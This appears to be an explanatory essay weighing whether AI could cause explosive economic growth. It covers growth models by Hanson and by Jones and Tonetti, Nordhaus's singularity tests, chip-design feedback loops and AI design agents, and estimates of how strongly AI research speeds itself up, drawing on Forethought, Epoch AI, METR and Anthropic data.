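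The share s also covers only the tasks that software does today. Very cheap software would take over tasks that people or other machines do now, which would raise its share of the work. Programmers have already moved bookkeeping, typesetting and ticket sales onto computers. A calculation with a fixed list of tasks cannot capture this kind of automation, which Jones and Tonetti regard as the main source of past growth.

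Finally, the formula gives a one-time rise in the level of output and doesn't cover later growth. If unlimited software helped researchers invent things faster, the gains would continue for years. The 2% figure is therefore a good reason to doubt that cheap code alone would cause an explosion, but it isn't a forecast for AI that can also do research and run factories.

### When machines can replace workers

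Hanson's model, the source of the computing price above, shows why full replacement could be different. In the model, output depends on labour, ordinary computers and other capital. Ordinary computers help human workers. Intelligent machines can replace them, but at first they cost too much to build.

While that remains true, better computers raise wages, and the slow growth of the human population holds the economy back. Once computers become cheap enough, firms build machines to do the work of people, and they can build as many as they need. Hanson derives a growth rate for both periods:

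growth = (general technology growth + a × population growth + c × fall in computer prices) / (1 − b − c)

Here a is the weight of human labour in production, b is the weight of ordinary capital and c is the weight of computers (in this formula, b is not the loop strength). Before intelligent machines, a is 0.25, b is 0.5 and c is 0.02. General technology grows by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Growth is then (1% + 0.4% + 0.7%)/0.48, or about 4.3% a year.

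Once computers replace labour, labour's weight (a) falls to zero and computers' weight (c) rises to 0.27. Growth becomes (1% + 9.4%)/0.23, or 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Computers improve no faster than before, but their improvement now applies to the quarter of production that used to depend on people.

The model assumes that computer prices keep halving indefinitely and that firms can build new machines instantly. It is also more favourable to machines than the weak-link model, because its elasticity of substitution is 1. If people keep jobs with a weight of 0.05, Hanson finds that the economy still doubles every 27 months, a growth rate of about 31%. With an elasticity well below 1, those jobs would take up a growing share of total spending and eventually slow the whole economy. Hanson also cited a projection from past trends that the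 economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. That date has passed, and the world economy still takes more than twenty years to double.

The basic mechanism doesn't depend on Hanson's numbers. While production still needs people, each new machine adds less output than the one before. If machines could do the work people do, doubling an economy's capital would also double its workforce and roughly double its output, as long as land, energy and raw materials kept up.

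Even full automation wouldn't guarantee explosive growth. A fully automated economy might invest 20% of its output, have capital worth 2.5 years of output and lose 5% of that capital to wear each year. New investment would add 8% to its capital each year and wear would remove 5%, so it would grow by 3% a year forever if its machines never improved. If each machine also became 4% more productive every year, growth would start at 7%, reach about 15% after 17 years and pass 30% after 34. Growth would accelerate because better machines would build more machines. Past computers could not produce this acceleration because people still had to do much of the work of making and using them.

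### Simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti use their model to simulate what happens as machines replace humans in the remaining tasks. Part of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output again. New ideas also get harder to find, as sharply as Jones estimated for the United States.

They consider two speeds of machine improvement, each under different assumptions about the hardest tasks. In the first scenario, machines keep improving at the pace of American private business. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

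| | Past pace continues | Every industry improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explodes, after at least 75 years of slow acceleration | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people always do 3% of tasks | Eventually falls towards 0.5% | Eventually falls towards 0.5% |

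If the past pace continues, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The figures for the faster scenario have already changed. In slides that Jones presented in May, growth starts at 4.7% and reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. This scenario also begins in 2020, but American output per person grew by 1.8% a year from 2019 to 2024, so its dates are already wrong. It still describes how the economy might develop once machines everywhere start improving that fast.

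Whether growth explodes depends mainly on the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. In the case where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never quite reaches it, growth explodes if Φ is above 1, even with a constant population. This corresponds to a loop strength b above zero. They estimate Φ from past data as

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of workers + yearly automation rate/(1−σ)) / yearly growth of output

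At past rates, workers improve by 0.5% a year, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks and output grows by 3%. With σ at 0.3, this gives (0.5 + 2.4)/3, or about 1. Raising the automation rate to the computer industry's 4% gives about 2.

At the past pace, the economy is close to the boundary between steady and explosive growth. Φ is 0.95 in the full simulation, and growth eventually settles at Φ/(1−Φ) times population growth. If population grows by 1% a year, that is 19% a year. With Φ at 0.90 it would be 9%, and with Φ at 0.98 it would be 49%. If population stops growing, as the UN expects for the world, growth fades towards zero in all three cases. The data are far from sufficient to distinguish between these values of Φ.

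At the past pace, the simulated economies also look almost identical for the first 75 years, whatever happens to the last tasks. Someone who saw only those years could not tell whether growth would later explode or collapse. Likewise, the history of computing is good evidence that making some tasks very cheap does not accelerate growth while people still do other essential tasks, but it can't show what would happen if machines did those too, because no large economy has reached that point.

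Past computing gives some evidence of how long the last tasks can take to automate. Jones's example is self-driving cars, which still do only a small part of all driving more than twenty years after a well-known 2005 race for driverless vehicles. *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a 2026 paper on AI in research, describes another recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if machines take over tasks fast enough, so the disagreement is largely about how fast that will happen.

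### Is the past pace a guide?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the weak-link model contains nothing specific to AI and would have looked familiar to an economist ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, but Coey writes that real firms would have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding production back.

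Firms have always had reasons to direct research toward automating expensive labor. High wages made it profitable to replace English textile workers in the eighteenth century and typists in the twentieth. The automation rate that Jones and Tonetti measured already reflects these efforts, and the tasks that people still do are presumably the ones that are hardest to automate. Directed research therefore speeds up growth in the model only if AI makes that research more effective than before.

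Coey gives some reasons to expect this. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier discoveries, which would make new ideas easier to find than they are in the model. It may also improve AI itself faster than it improves other technology, which the model cannot represent because it has a single stock of ideas. Coey also suggests extending the model to include digital workers, whose numbers grow through investment, and to allow people and machines to work together on a task. Digital workers would ease the shortage of human labour, but mostly in tasks that don't require a body. Tools that make a nurse or an electrician faster would help with some of the physical tasks.

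Coey offers these as suggestions for a better model and acknowledges that proposing extensions is much easier than building them. Jones and Tonetti published a new version of their paper eighteen days after Coey's post. It still has a single stock of ideas, and it still uses past values for how hard ideas are to find. Their partial answer is the faster scenario, which allows AI to depart from past patterns, and they expect reality to fall between the two speeds.

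Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks even the faster scenario is too slow. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's scenario. He accepts the model's structure and thinks it would give results like his with his assumptions. His main disagreement is about robots, which he expects to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030.

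McCluskey argues that AI systems began learning across many tasks about a decade ago, too recently to have much effect on data that end between 2017 and 2023. A long record of machines that each did one thing may be a poor guide to a machine that can learn almost anything. But his forecast requires much faster automation. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023, according to the ChatGPT estimates. To bring that down to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about 34% of the remaining tasks every year, roughly 20 times the past rate for private business and eight times the rate in the computer industry.

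McCluskey also argues that an economy can grow without automating every hard task. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may do for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects that by about 2030 AI will do whichever of these tasks growth requires, and thinks the rest won't matter for industrial expansion.

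This is McCluskey's strongest point, because the model does not distinguish between tasks that produce machines and tasks that serve people. It has one final product, which people can eat, invest or spend on research, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers holds back the production of robots. A real robot factory could expand without them. People might then spend a growing share of their income on teachers and nurses, which would hold back measured GDP even while the output of factories, mines and power stations grew very fast. But a robot factory does need electricians, managers, negotiators and building permits. McCluskey himself expects limits after 2030, mostly from energy and other things besides human labour.

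His disagreement with Jones is mostly about when machines will become that capable, which isn't typical of the wider debate. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the experts they surveyed disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

### Tests for an approaching acceleration

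In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear in economic data before growth took off. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which growth rises sharply because improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy. He considered the main question to be how easily information can replace other inputs, that is, whether the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above or below 1.

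He proposed six tests of whether a singularity was near and concluded that it was not. If one were near, for example, productivity growth should have been rising, but it was slowing. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that by "not near" he meant not before 2100. The Stanford lab's tracker repeats three of the tests and adds other indicators. The table shows the tracker's results from July 2026 alongside figures from Jones and Tonetti.

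| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Recent evidence |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Most estimates of the elasticity are below 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Rising, but only 42% in private business in 2023 |
| Capital grows faster than output | The lab dropped this test because the ratio might eventually fall instead |
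| Information technology's share of capital rises | Its share of equipment is back to the level of the early 2000s, but its share of income has fallen since then |
| More productivity growth goes unmeasured | No regular estimates |

The lab follows 12 indicators. In July it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence for a transformation and two as strong evidence, and it saw "no decisive evidence" overall. Real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild since the previous edition. The two strong signs are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which have been rising for a long time. The lab compares each indicator with where it would probably be if its trend had levelled off in 2010, so an old trend can count as strong evidence even if it hasn't changed recently.

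Some economists think the data already show productivity growth starting to rise. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who inferred from rising output and falling employment in information technology that AI was making a large contribution. But this can happen in one industry without changing growth in the whole economy, and five months later the lab still found no break in productivity.

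The tests might also miss a real acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's central simulation at the past pace, growth rises for decades while capital's share of income stays close to 37%, so watching for the share to approach 100% would not reveal the change. Growth itself would at first rise by only a few tenths of a percentage point, which ordinary booms and recessions could easily hide.

Another of the lab's indicators is a closer test of whether machines can expand without human labour. It tracks how much of each dollar spent on electronics ultimately goes to the owners of capital and how much goes to workers, including those at every supplier. If machines could make more machines with no human help, the capital share would be 100%. So far, the capital share has been flat or falling slightly.

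## Chip design: computers that help build computers

Engineers design each new generation of chips with software that runs on the previous generation. Better chips make the software faster, and faster software helps engineers design better chips. Most other industries only use computers, so any benefit their work brings to computing is slow and indirect. If technology that improves itself tends to accelerate, the chip industry is a good place to look for that acceleration.

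### Which steps the software took over

Engineers drew the circuits of the first microprocessors by hand. A large chip now has tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, which is too many to draw by hand. Engineers instead write register transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit should do at each tick of its clock. Software turns this code into a circuit and does most of the physical design. Physical design includes dividing the chip into areas, placing the components, routing the wires between them, checking that signals arrive on time and preparing the masks that print the circuit onto silicon (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*).

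Engineers still do the work at the start and end of chip design. They decide what the chip is for, divide the job among its parts, write the RTL and approve the finished design before a factory makes it. They also share verification, or checking that the chip does what it should, with software. The software simulates the circuit, but until recently engineers chose most of the tests and worked out why a test had failed.

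Circuit design is only part of making better chips. Transistors shrink because other researchers improve the machines and chemical processes that make them. Those researchers use computers too, but they still have to test their ideas on real silicon.

### A steady doubling with ever more researchers

Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives counts of 3,500 in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years. Engineers in 2022 had computers millions of times more powerful than engineers had in 1972, but each doubling still took about two years.

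By other measures, progress has slowed. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and that most of the others think it already has. Tightly packed transistors are hard to keep cool, the smallest are only about ten atoms wide, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Chipmakers have kept the transistor count rising partly by making chips bigger or joining them together. Apple's M1 Ultra, for example, has 114 billion transistors because it joins two chips.

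*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much research the steady doubling required. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers improve a technology by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing firms' research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers. The result is the number of these workers the budget could have hired, so it also counts spending on computers and laboratory equipment. In the chip industry, this number rose more than 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell by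 a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

The decline is large by every measure, but its size depends on which research is counted and how progress is measured. In the working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tried narrower and broader definitions of chip research across the industry and found declines of 8-fold to 26-fold. When they measured progress by the industry's total factor productivity instead, the decline was 5-fold to 13-fold, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bui's (2025) slides on the published paper.

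Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. By its rounded figures, chips had become 32 million times denser, and doubling their density again took 25 times as many researchers. Each later researcher was therefore adding over a million times as many transistors as earlier ones had. This is a fair objection to saying that ideas have become "harder" to find. But growth accelerates only if the percentage rate rises, so percentages are the right measure for this question.

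### A loop slightly too weak to accelerate

In Jones's research equation, β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and with a fixed number of researchers the loop strength b is −β. Bloom and colleagues estimate β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology. For chips, research productivity falls 6.8% a year, and a two-year doubling time is a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. The table compares chips with the whole American economy, where Bloom and colleagues measure technology by total factor productivity.

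| | Chips, 1971–2014 | US economy since the 1930s |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the technology | 35% a year | About 1.5% a year |
| Rise in research effort | 18-fold | 23-fold |
| Fall in research productivity | 18-fold | 41-fold |
| β | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Loop strength with fixed effort | −0.2 | −3.4 |
| Difficulty of each doubling compared with the last | 1.15 times | Over 10 times |

The estimate for the whole economy is close to the 3.1 that Roodman cites. Chips have a much smaller β than the economy as a whole, but their research productivity fell faster each year because chip technology advanced so much further. Nearly every industry wanted better chips, so it was worthwhile for firms to keep adding researchers, who used up the easy ideas sooner.

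Assuming b = −0.2, if chip firms had kept their effort at its 1971 level, density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three million-fold. By then each doubling would have taken nearly eight years.

These figures already include the help engineers got from better computers. A faster machine that lets the same budget achieve more raises measured research productivity. Productivity still fell, so better tools did not make up for the growing difficulty of each step. Without those tools, b would presumably have been even lower.

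Yet progress was extremely fast. *Draft for comment*, an essay about the paper, points out that ideas can get harder to find without causing stagnation, and chips are a clear example. Doubling every two years means growing by 41% a year, more than the 30% that would count as explosive growth for the world economy. An economy growing at this constant rate would become a million times larger in 40 years. Moore's law is therefore evidence against acceleration, but it also shows that a technology can grow at an explosive rate for decades even if its feedback loop is too weak to make growth accelerate.

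Thorstad replies that this is still too slow for the sudden leap in machine intelligence that some people predict, since a thousandfold increase would take 20 years.

### What critics infer from existing machines

Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that machines designing better machines would be less of a change than it sounds. He cites the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described Intel as a superintelligence that already improves itself. Intel's people and computers can together do what no unaided person could, and each faster chip lets them run better simulations for designing the next one. Yet Naam observed that Intel's growth was slowing. Vinding adds that even a million times as many software designers would soon run into other limits, such as hardware production and energy, so an explosion in AI would require an explosion in the whole economy.

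This is a good argument against the claim that any system that improves itself must explode. Intel's slowing growth is weaker evidence about technology, because a firm can run out of new customers while its products keep improving just as quickly. Vinding also doubts that human engineers are the main bottleneck. The history of chip design can't settle this, because every design team so far has included people. Even when a program routes wires better than any engineer, people still do the other tasks.

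In his second post for Princeton CITP, Felten suggests that smarter machines might be only slightly better at designing machines. Chess programs improved in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially. He calculates that if machine design is like chess, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. The loop strength b would then be close to −1, far below the −0.2 for chips.

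But the scale makes the improvement in chess look smaller than it was. Felten uses Elo ratings, on which a player with a 100-point lead should score 64% against an opponent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a 1,000-point lead means odds of over 300 to 1. A straight line on this scale therefore means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. During this steady climb, computers went from losing to strong players to beating the world champion, as IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997.

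The odds of winning a chess game are no better a guide to design ability than the rating, though. The feedback loop depends on how much sooner a better designer produces the next improvement, which chess doesn't measure. Felten finds diminishing returns like those in his chess example very plausible for machine design, but he accepts that nobody knows, and says that people who predict an explosion need to explain why the returns would be better.

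Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining problems easier, because the difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents". Even weak diminishing returns add up over many rounds of improvement. At the rate for chips, 50 more doublings would make further progress about 1,000 times as hard. He also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that the pattern Felten describes in chess also appears in weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, where exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

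Thorstad is right that AI researchers would be searching for the same ideas as human researchers, but there could be far more of them. He acknowledges in a footnote that diminishing research productivity is about how much a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI could do. His argument is strong if the number of researchers grows slowly, as it has so far, and much weaker if it could grow as fast as computing power.

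### If machines replaced the engineers

Between 1971 and 2014, research effort in the chip industry grew 18-fold while chips became about three million times denser. If computers could have replaced the engineers, the research workforce might have grown along with computing power. Jones's equation then gives a loop strength, b, of λ − β. With λ at 1, the value Bloom and colleagues use, b would rise from −0.2 to 0.8. Each doubling of density would still make the next one 15% harder, but it would also double the number of researchers. With λ at 3/4, which they try as a check, b would be about 0.6.

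The same change would raise b only to −2.4 for the economy as a whole. So chips are one of the technologies in which replacing human researchers could make the most difference, even though critics use them as evidence against an explosion.

A b of 0.8 is far too high for a forecast. Starting from 35% a year, growth would become infinite in less than four years, and chipmakers can take most of that time to build a factory. The calculation assumes that a chip with twice as many transistors does twice as much research, but evidence from chess and weather prediction gives reason to doubt this. It also assumes that experiments on silicon speed up as much as thinking does, and that β stays at 0.2 even as transistors approach the size of atoms.

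However, the loop could be much weaker than this and still accelerate. If β is 0.2, growth accelerates as long as each doubling of density increases total research by more than 15%. Human engineers could not multiply that fast without ever larger budgets. Whether AI researchers could depends on how much chip research they can do without waiting for people, factories or experiments.

### AI agents in chip design

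Chip designers have recently begun to give AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out a series of steps, some of the tasks that engineers still do. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) surveys research on agents for stages of design from the written specification to the final layout. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which dominate the market for design software, all now offer agents.

Companies claim that AI saves a lot of time in chip design. Cadence says its agents make one part of verification at Nvidia more than 40 times faster, cutting a typical five-week cycle to less than a day, according to Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA* (2026). Siemens claims to cut design time by up to ten times, as Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time* reports. *CHIA* (2026) cites a paper in which another company,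 Verkor, says its agent built an accelerator, a chip for running AI models, in 80 hours.

These numbers deserve caution. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) found that every speedup it examined came from the software companies or their customers. Many were "up to" figures, and they measured different things against different baselines. The agents also depend on older design programs to check their work, and Synopsys says that human engineers "will and must always be in the loop".

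Academic tests so far give more evidence about the quality of the circuits than about the time saved. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, had AI agents design circuits for 11 tasks. The circuits ran 2.6 times as fast on average when the agents started in a higher-level language and then refined the RTL, instead of writing RTL from the start. This is useful for deciding how to use agents, but the study didn't compare them with a human team.

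Even if Cadence's figure is accurate, a whole project would speed up by much less. If verification takes half of a 24-month project, making all of it 40 times faster would cut the project to a little over 12 months, and making it instantaneous would save only another nine days. The other 12 months of work would take as long as before, and the factory would still have to make the chip.

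## AI research: the loop as it stands in 2026

If AI can improve itself without long physical delays, it will probably do so through software, because a company can use a better training method on chips it already owns, while a better chip has to be manufactured first. AI systems already write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the companies that build them, so there is now some direct evidence of how strong this feedback loop is.

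People often conflate three claims: that AI progress is fast, that it is accelerating, and that the economy is accelerating. Transistor counts grew fast for fifty years without accelerating, and computers became far more powerful while the economy kept growing at its old pace. Evidence for one of these claims therefore may not settle the other two.

### When software would speed itself up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, considers a future in which AI systems do all the work of improving AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Software here means everything except the hardware, including a model's design, training methods and training data. Better software lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which then improve the software further.

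The report illustrates this with imaginary research papers. At the start, the chips can run one automated researcher, which writes one paper a month, and doubling the software's efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers then need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months to write the 18 after that. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

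Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling takes 1.5 months and the third takes just over one. In this model, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both examples, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. r is 0.63 in the example that slows down and 1.7 in the one that accelerates. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but twice the workforce is doing it, so growth is exponential. Once AI does all the research, software progress can accelerate by itself only if r is above 1.

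When λ is 1 in Jones's equation, r is 1/β and the loop strength b is 1 − 1/r. The β of 0.2 for chips gives an r of 5, which matches Forethought's figure for the chips used in AI. The β of 3.4 for the American economy gives an r of 0.3.

### Estimates from human researchers

Forethought estimates r from the work of human researchers. When growth is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For computer algorithms in general, efficiency typically improved by 28% a year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. These rates give an r of about 4, though Forethought advises treating this figure with great caution.

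The research group Epoch AI made a more careful estimate of r for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within fixed limits), 1.6 for systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

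Language models are the most likely basis for automated researchers. Forethought estimates that their efficiency doubles about every six months, a compromise between doubling times of eight months for training and a little under four for running them. It then raises its estimate of r, which might double because companies also improve models after the main training, and might double again because new abilities matter more than doing old tasks with less compute. Its best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4.

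Both adjustments are judgements, and they matter a lot. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of the fields Epoch studied, and without the adjustments, the r of 1.4 for image recognition only slightly favours acceleration. The lower end of the range implies that progress would slow.

### Automated researchers still need chips

These estimates also credit researchers with progress that may have depended on more computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models.

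Suppose software efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles. If researchers are the only input, r is about 1.6, which implies acceleration. But suppose the computing power for experiments also grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has, and accounts for half of research effort. Total effort then grows about 2.6-fold a year, and r falls to 1.2. With a fixed number of chips, automation could multiply only the other half of the effort, which cuts the strength of the loop to 0.6 and implies that progress would slow down.

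Forethought lowers its best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 because of this problem, but also suggests ways around it. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Automated researchers could plan experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. They could also rely on small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power.

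Efficiency gains make experiments cheaper, but they did so in the past too, so the historical estimates already include this benefit. Much more careful planning by a huge automated workforce would be new, but nobody knows how many experiments it could replace.

Small experiments may also miss important ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some ideas may work only with more computing power than anyone has used before, in which case a company with a fixed number of chips would eventually run out of usable ideas. But researchers may have looked for such ideas because they expected more chips every year, and with a fixed supply they might have found different ones.

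Training time also limits how short each pass through the loop can get, since a leading model can take months to train. Forethought argues that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train models faster. If software becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for building a better model. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

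The table shows how much r matters if the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until 8 times as efficient | Time until 64 times as efficient | Time until infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 7 months | 5 years 3 months | Never |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 6 months | Never |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 2.2 months | 3.0 months | 3.4 months |
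| 4 | 0.59 times | 1.9 months | 2.4 months | 2.5 months |

Even with r at 0.5, software would become eight times as efficient in seven months, instead of a year and a half at the current pace. This speedup comes from the sudden increase in the workforce. Forethought calculates that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and many millions within a few years. The value of r determines whether progress then slows or keeps accelerating.

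The one-month figure is a rough guess, and the burst could start more slowly. The first automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### More code than research

AI does not yet do all the research, and most of the evidence about how much it helps comes from programming. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run trials timing software developers with and without AI tools. In the first, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the experiment.

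Self-reported gains are larger. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said AI made them about three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Their estimate of the increase in value rose from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR saw reasons to doubt the size of these numbers, but the gap between speed and value is still interesting.

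The same gap appears in data from the AI company Anthropic. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In July, METR (2026) estimated the effect on research. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula puts their total output at 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times its old level. Output more than doubled under every formula METR tried.

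That conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer or worse code for the same job, the gain is smaller. The gain could also be larger, because the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding.

Anthropic's staff gave a still higher estimate. In a survey the company published in April alongside its model Claude Mythos Preview, they said AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and criticised its sample size and how it framed its questions.

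Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, objects that the company has shown "just faster coding", entirely under human control. That fairly describes the code figures, but Anthropic also tested research judgement by comparing its models' decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic ran this test itself, and choosing a better next step is only part of running a research project.

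### Is the help strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues set out what it would take for AI's help to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that continues without more people or chips. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better software on AI > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. They set this return at 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure how good AI is with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that each doubling of software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

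The loop can therefore sustain itself only if 4.5 extra points double research effort, which is a gain of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was 9% per point. The table shows the same calculation for METR's figures, although they cover slightly different periods and, for the survey, different workers.

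| Rise in productivity over 16 points | Source of the figure | Rise per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Low end of METR's survey | 2% |
| 2 times | High end of METR's survey | 4% |
| 2.8 times | METR's estimate from Anthropic's code | 7% |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff's estimate | 9% |
| About 10 times | Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 15% |

Even these figures probably overstate the strength of the loop, because they measure only gains in people's productivity, and research also needs chips. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If people account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. Making them twice as productive raises it by about 1.5% per point.

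On those assumptions, the loop would need to be about five to ten times stronger. The software engineer Ramez Naam gives the same range. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he expects very rapid progress but no sudden explosion soon, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

The loop is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over the past two years may therefore understate what the next few points will add.

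Their paper suggests another way to measure the effect, based on the share of research spending that goes on running AI. They multiply this share by a number for how far better AI can substitute for running more AI, which they estimate at 0.15 to 0.3 from a 2023 study. To reach the 15% threshold, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but that could mean a rise from 0.1% to 10%.

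A self-sustaining acceleration could also be brief. AI may help most with improvements that are easy to test, such as making a program use its chips more fully. If the program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed. The parts of the process that AI can't improve would then limit further progress.

### Fast or accelerating?

AI can improve quickly without a feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows this in a simple model, where more productive research speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying. Growth in computing power has a similar effect. Each year, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold and software efficiency has tripled, which together are equivalent to 12 to 15 times as much computing power. At 4.5 points per doubling, that adds 16 to 18 points a year to the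 Epoch index, more than half of it from extra computing power.

A straight line on the index therefore indicates fast but not accelerating progress. But *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the length of tasks AI can complete, notes that progress on Epoch's index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted data Epoch had held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

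This change probably came too early for automated research to have caused it. Claude Code did not exist until a year later, and METR's first trial found that AI was still slowing experienced developers down in early 2025. The evidence better fits a new technique that raised the rate of progress once than a self-sustaining loop, which would have to keep raising it.

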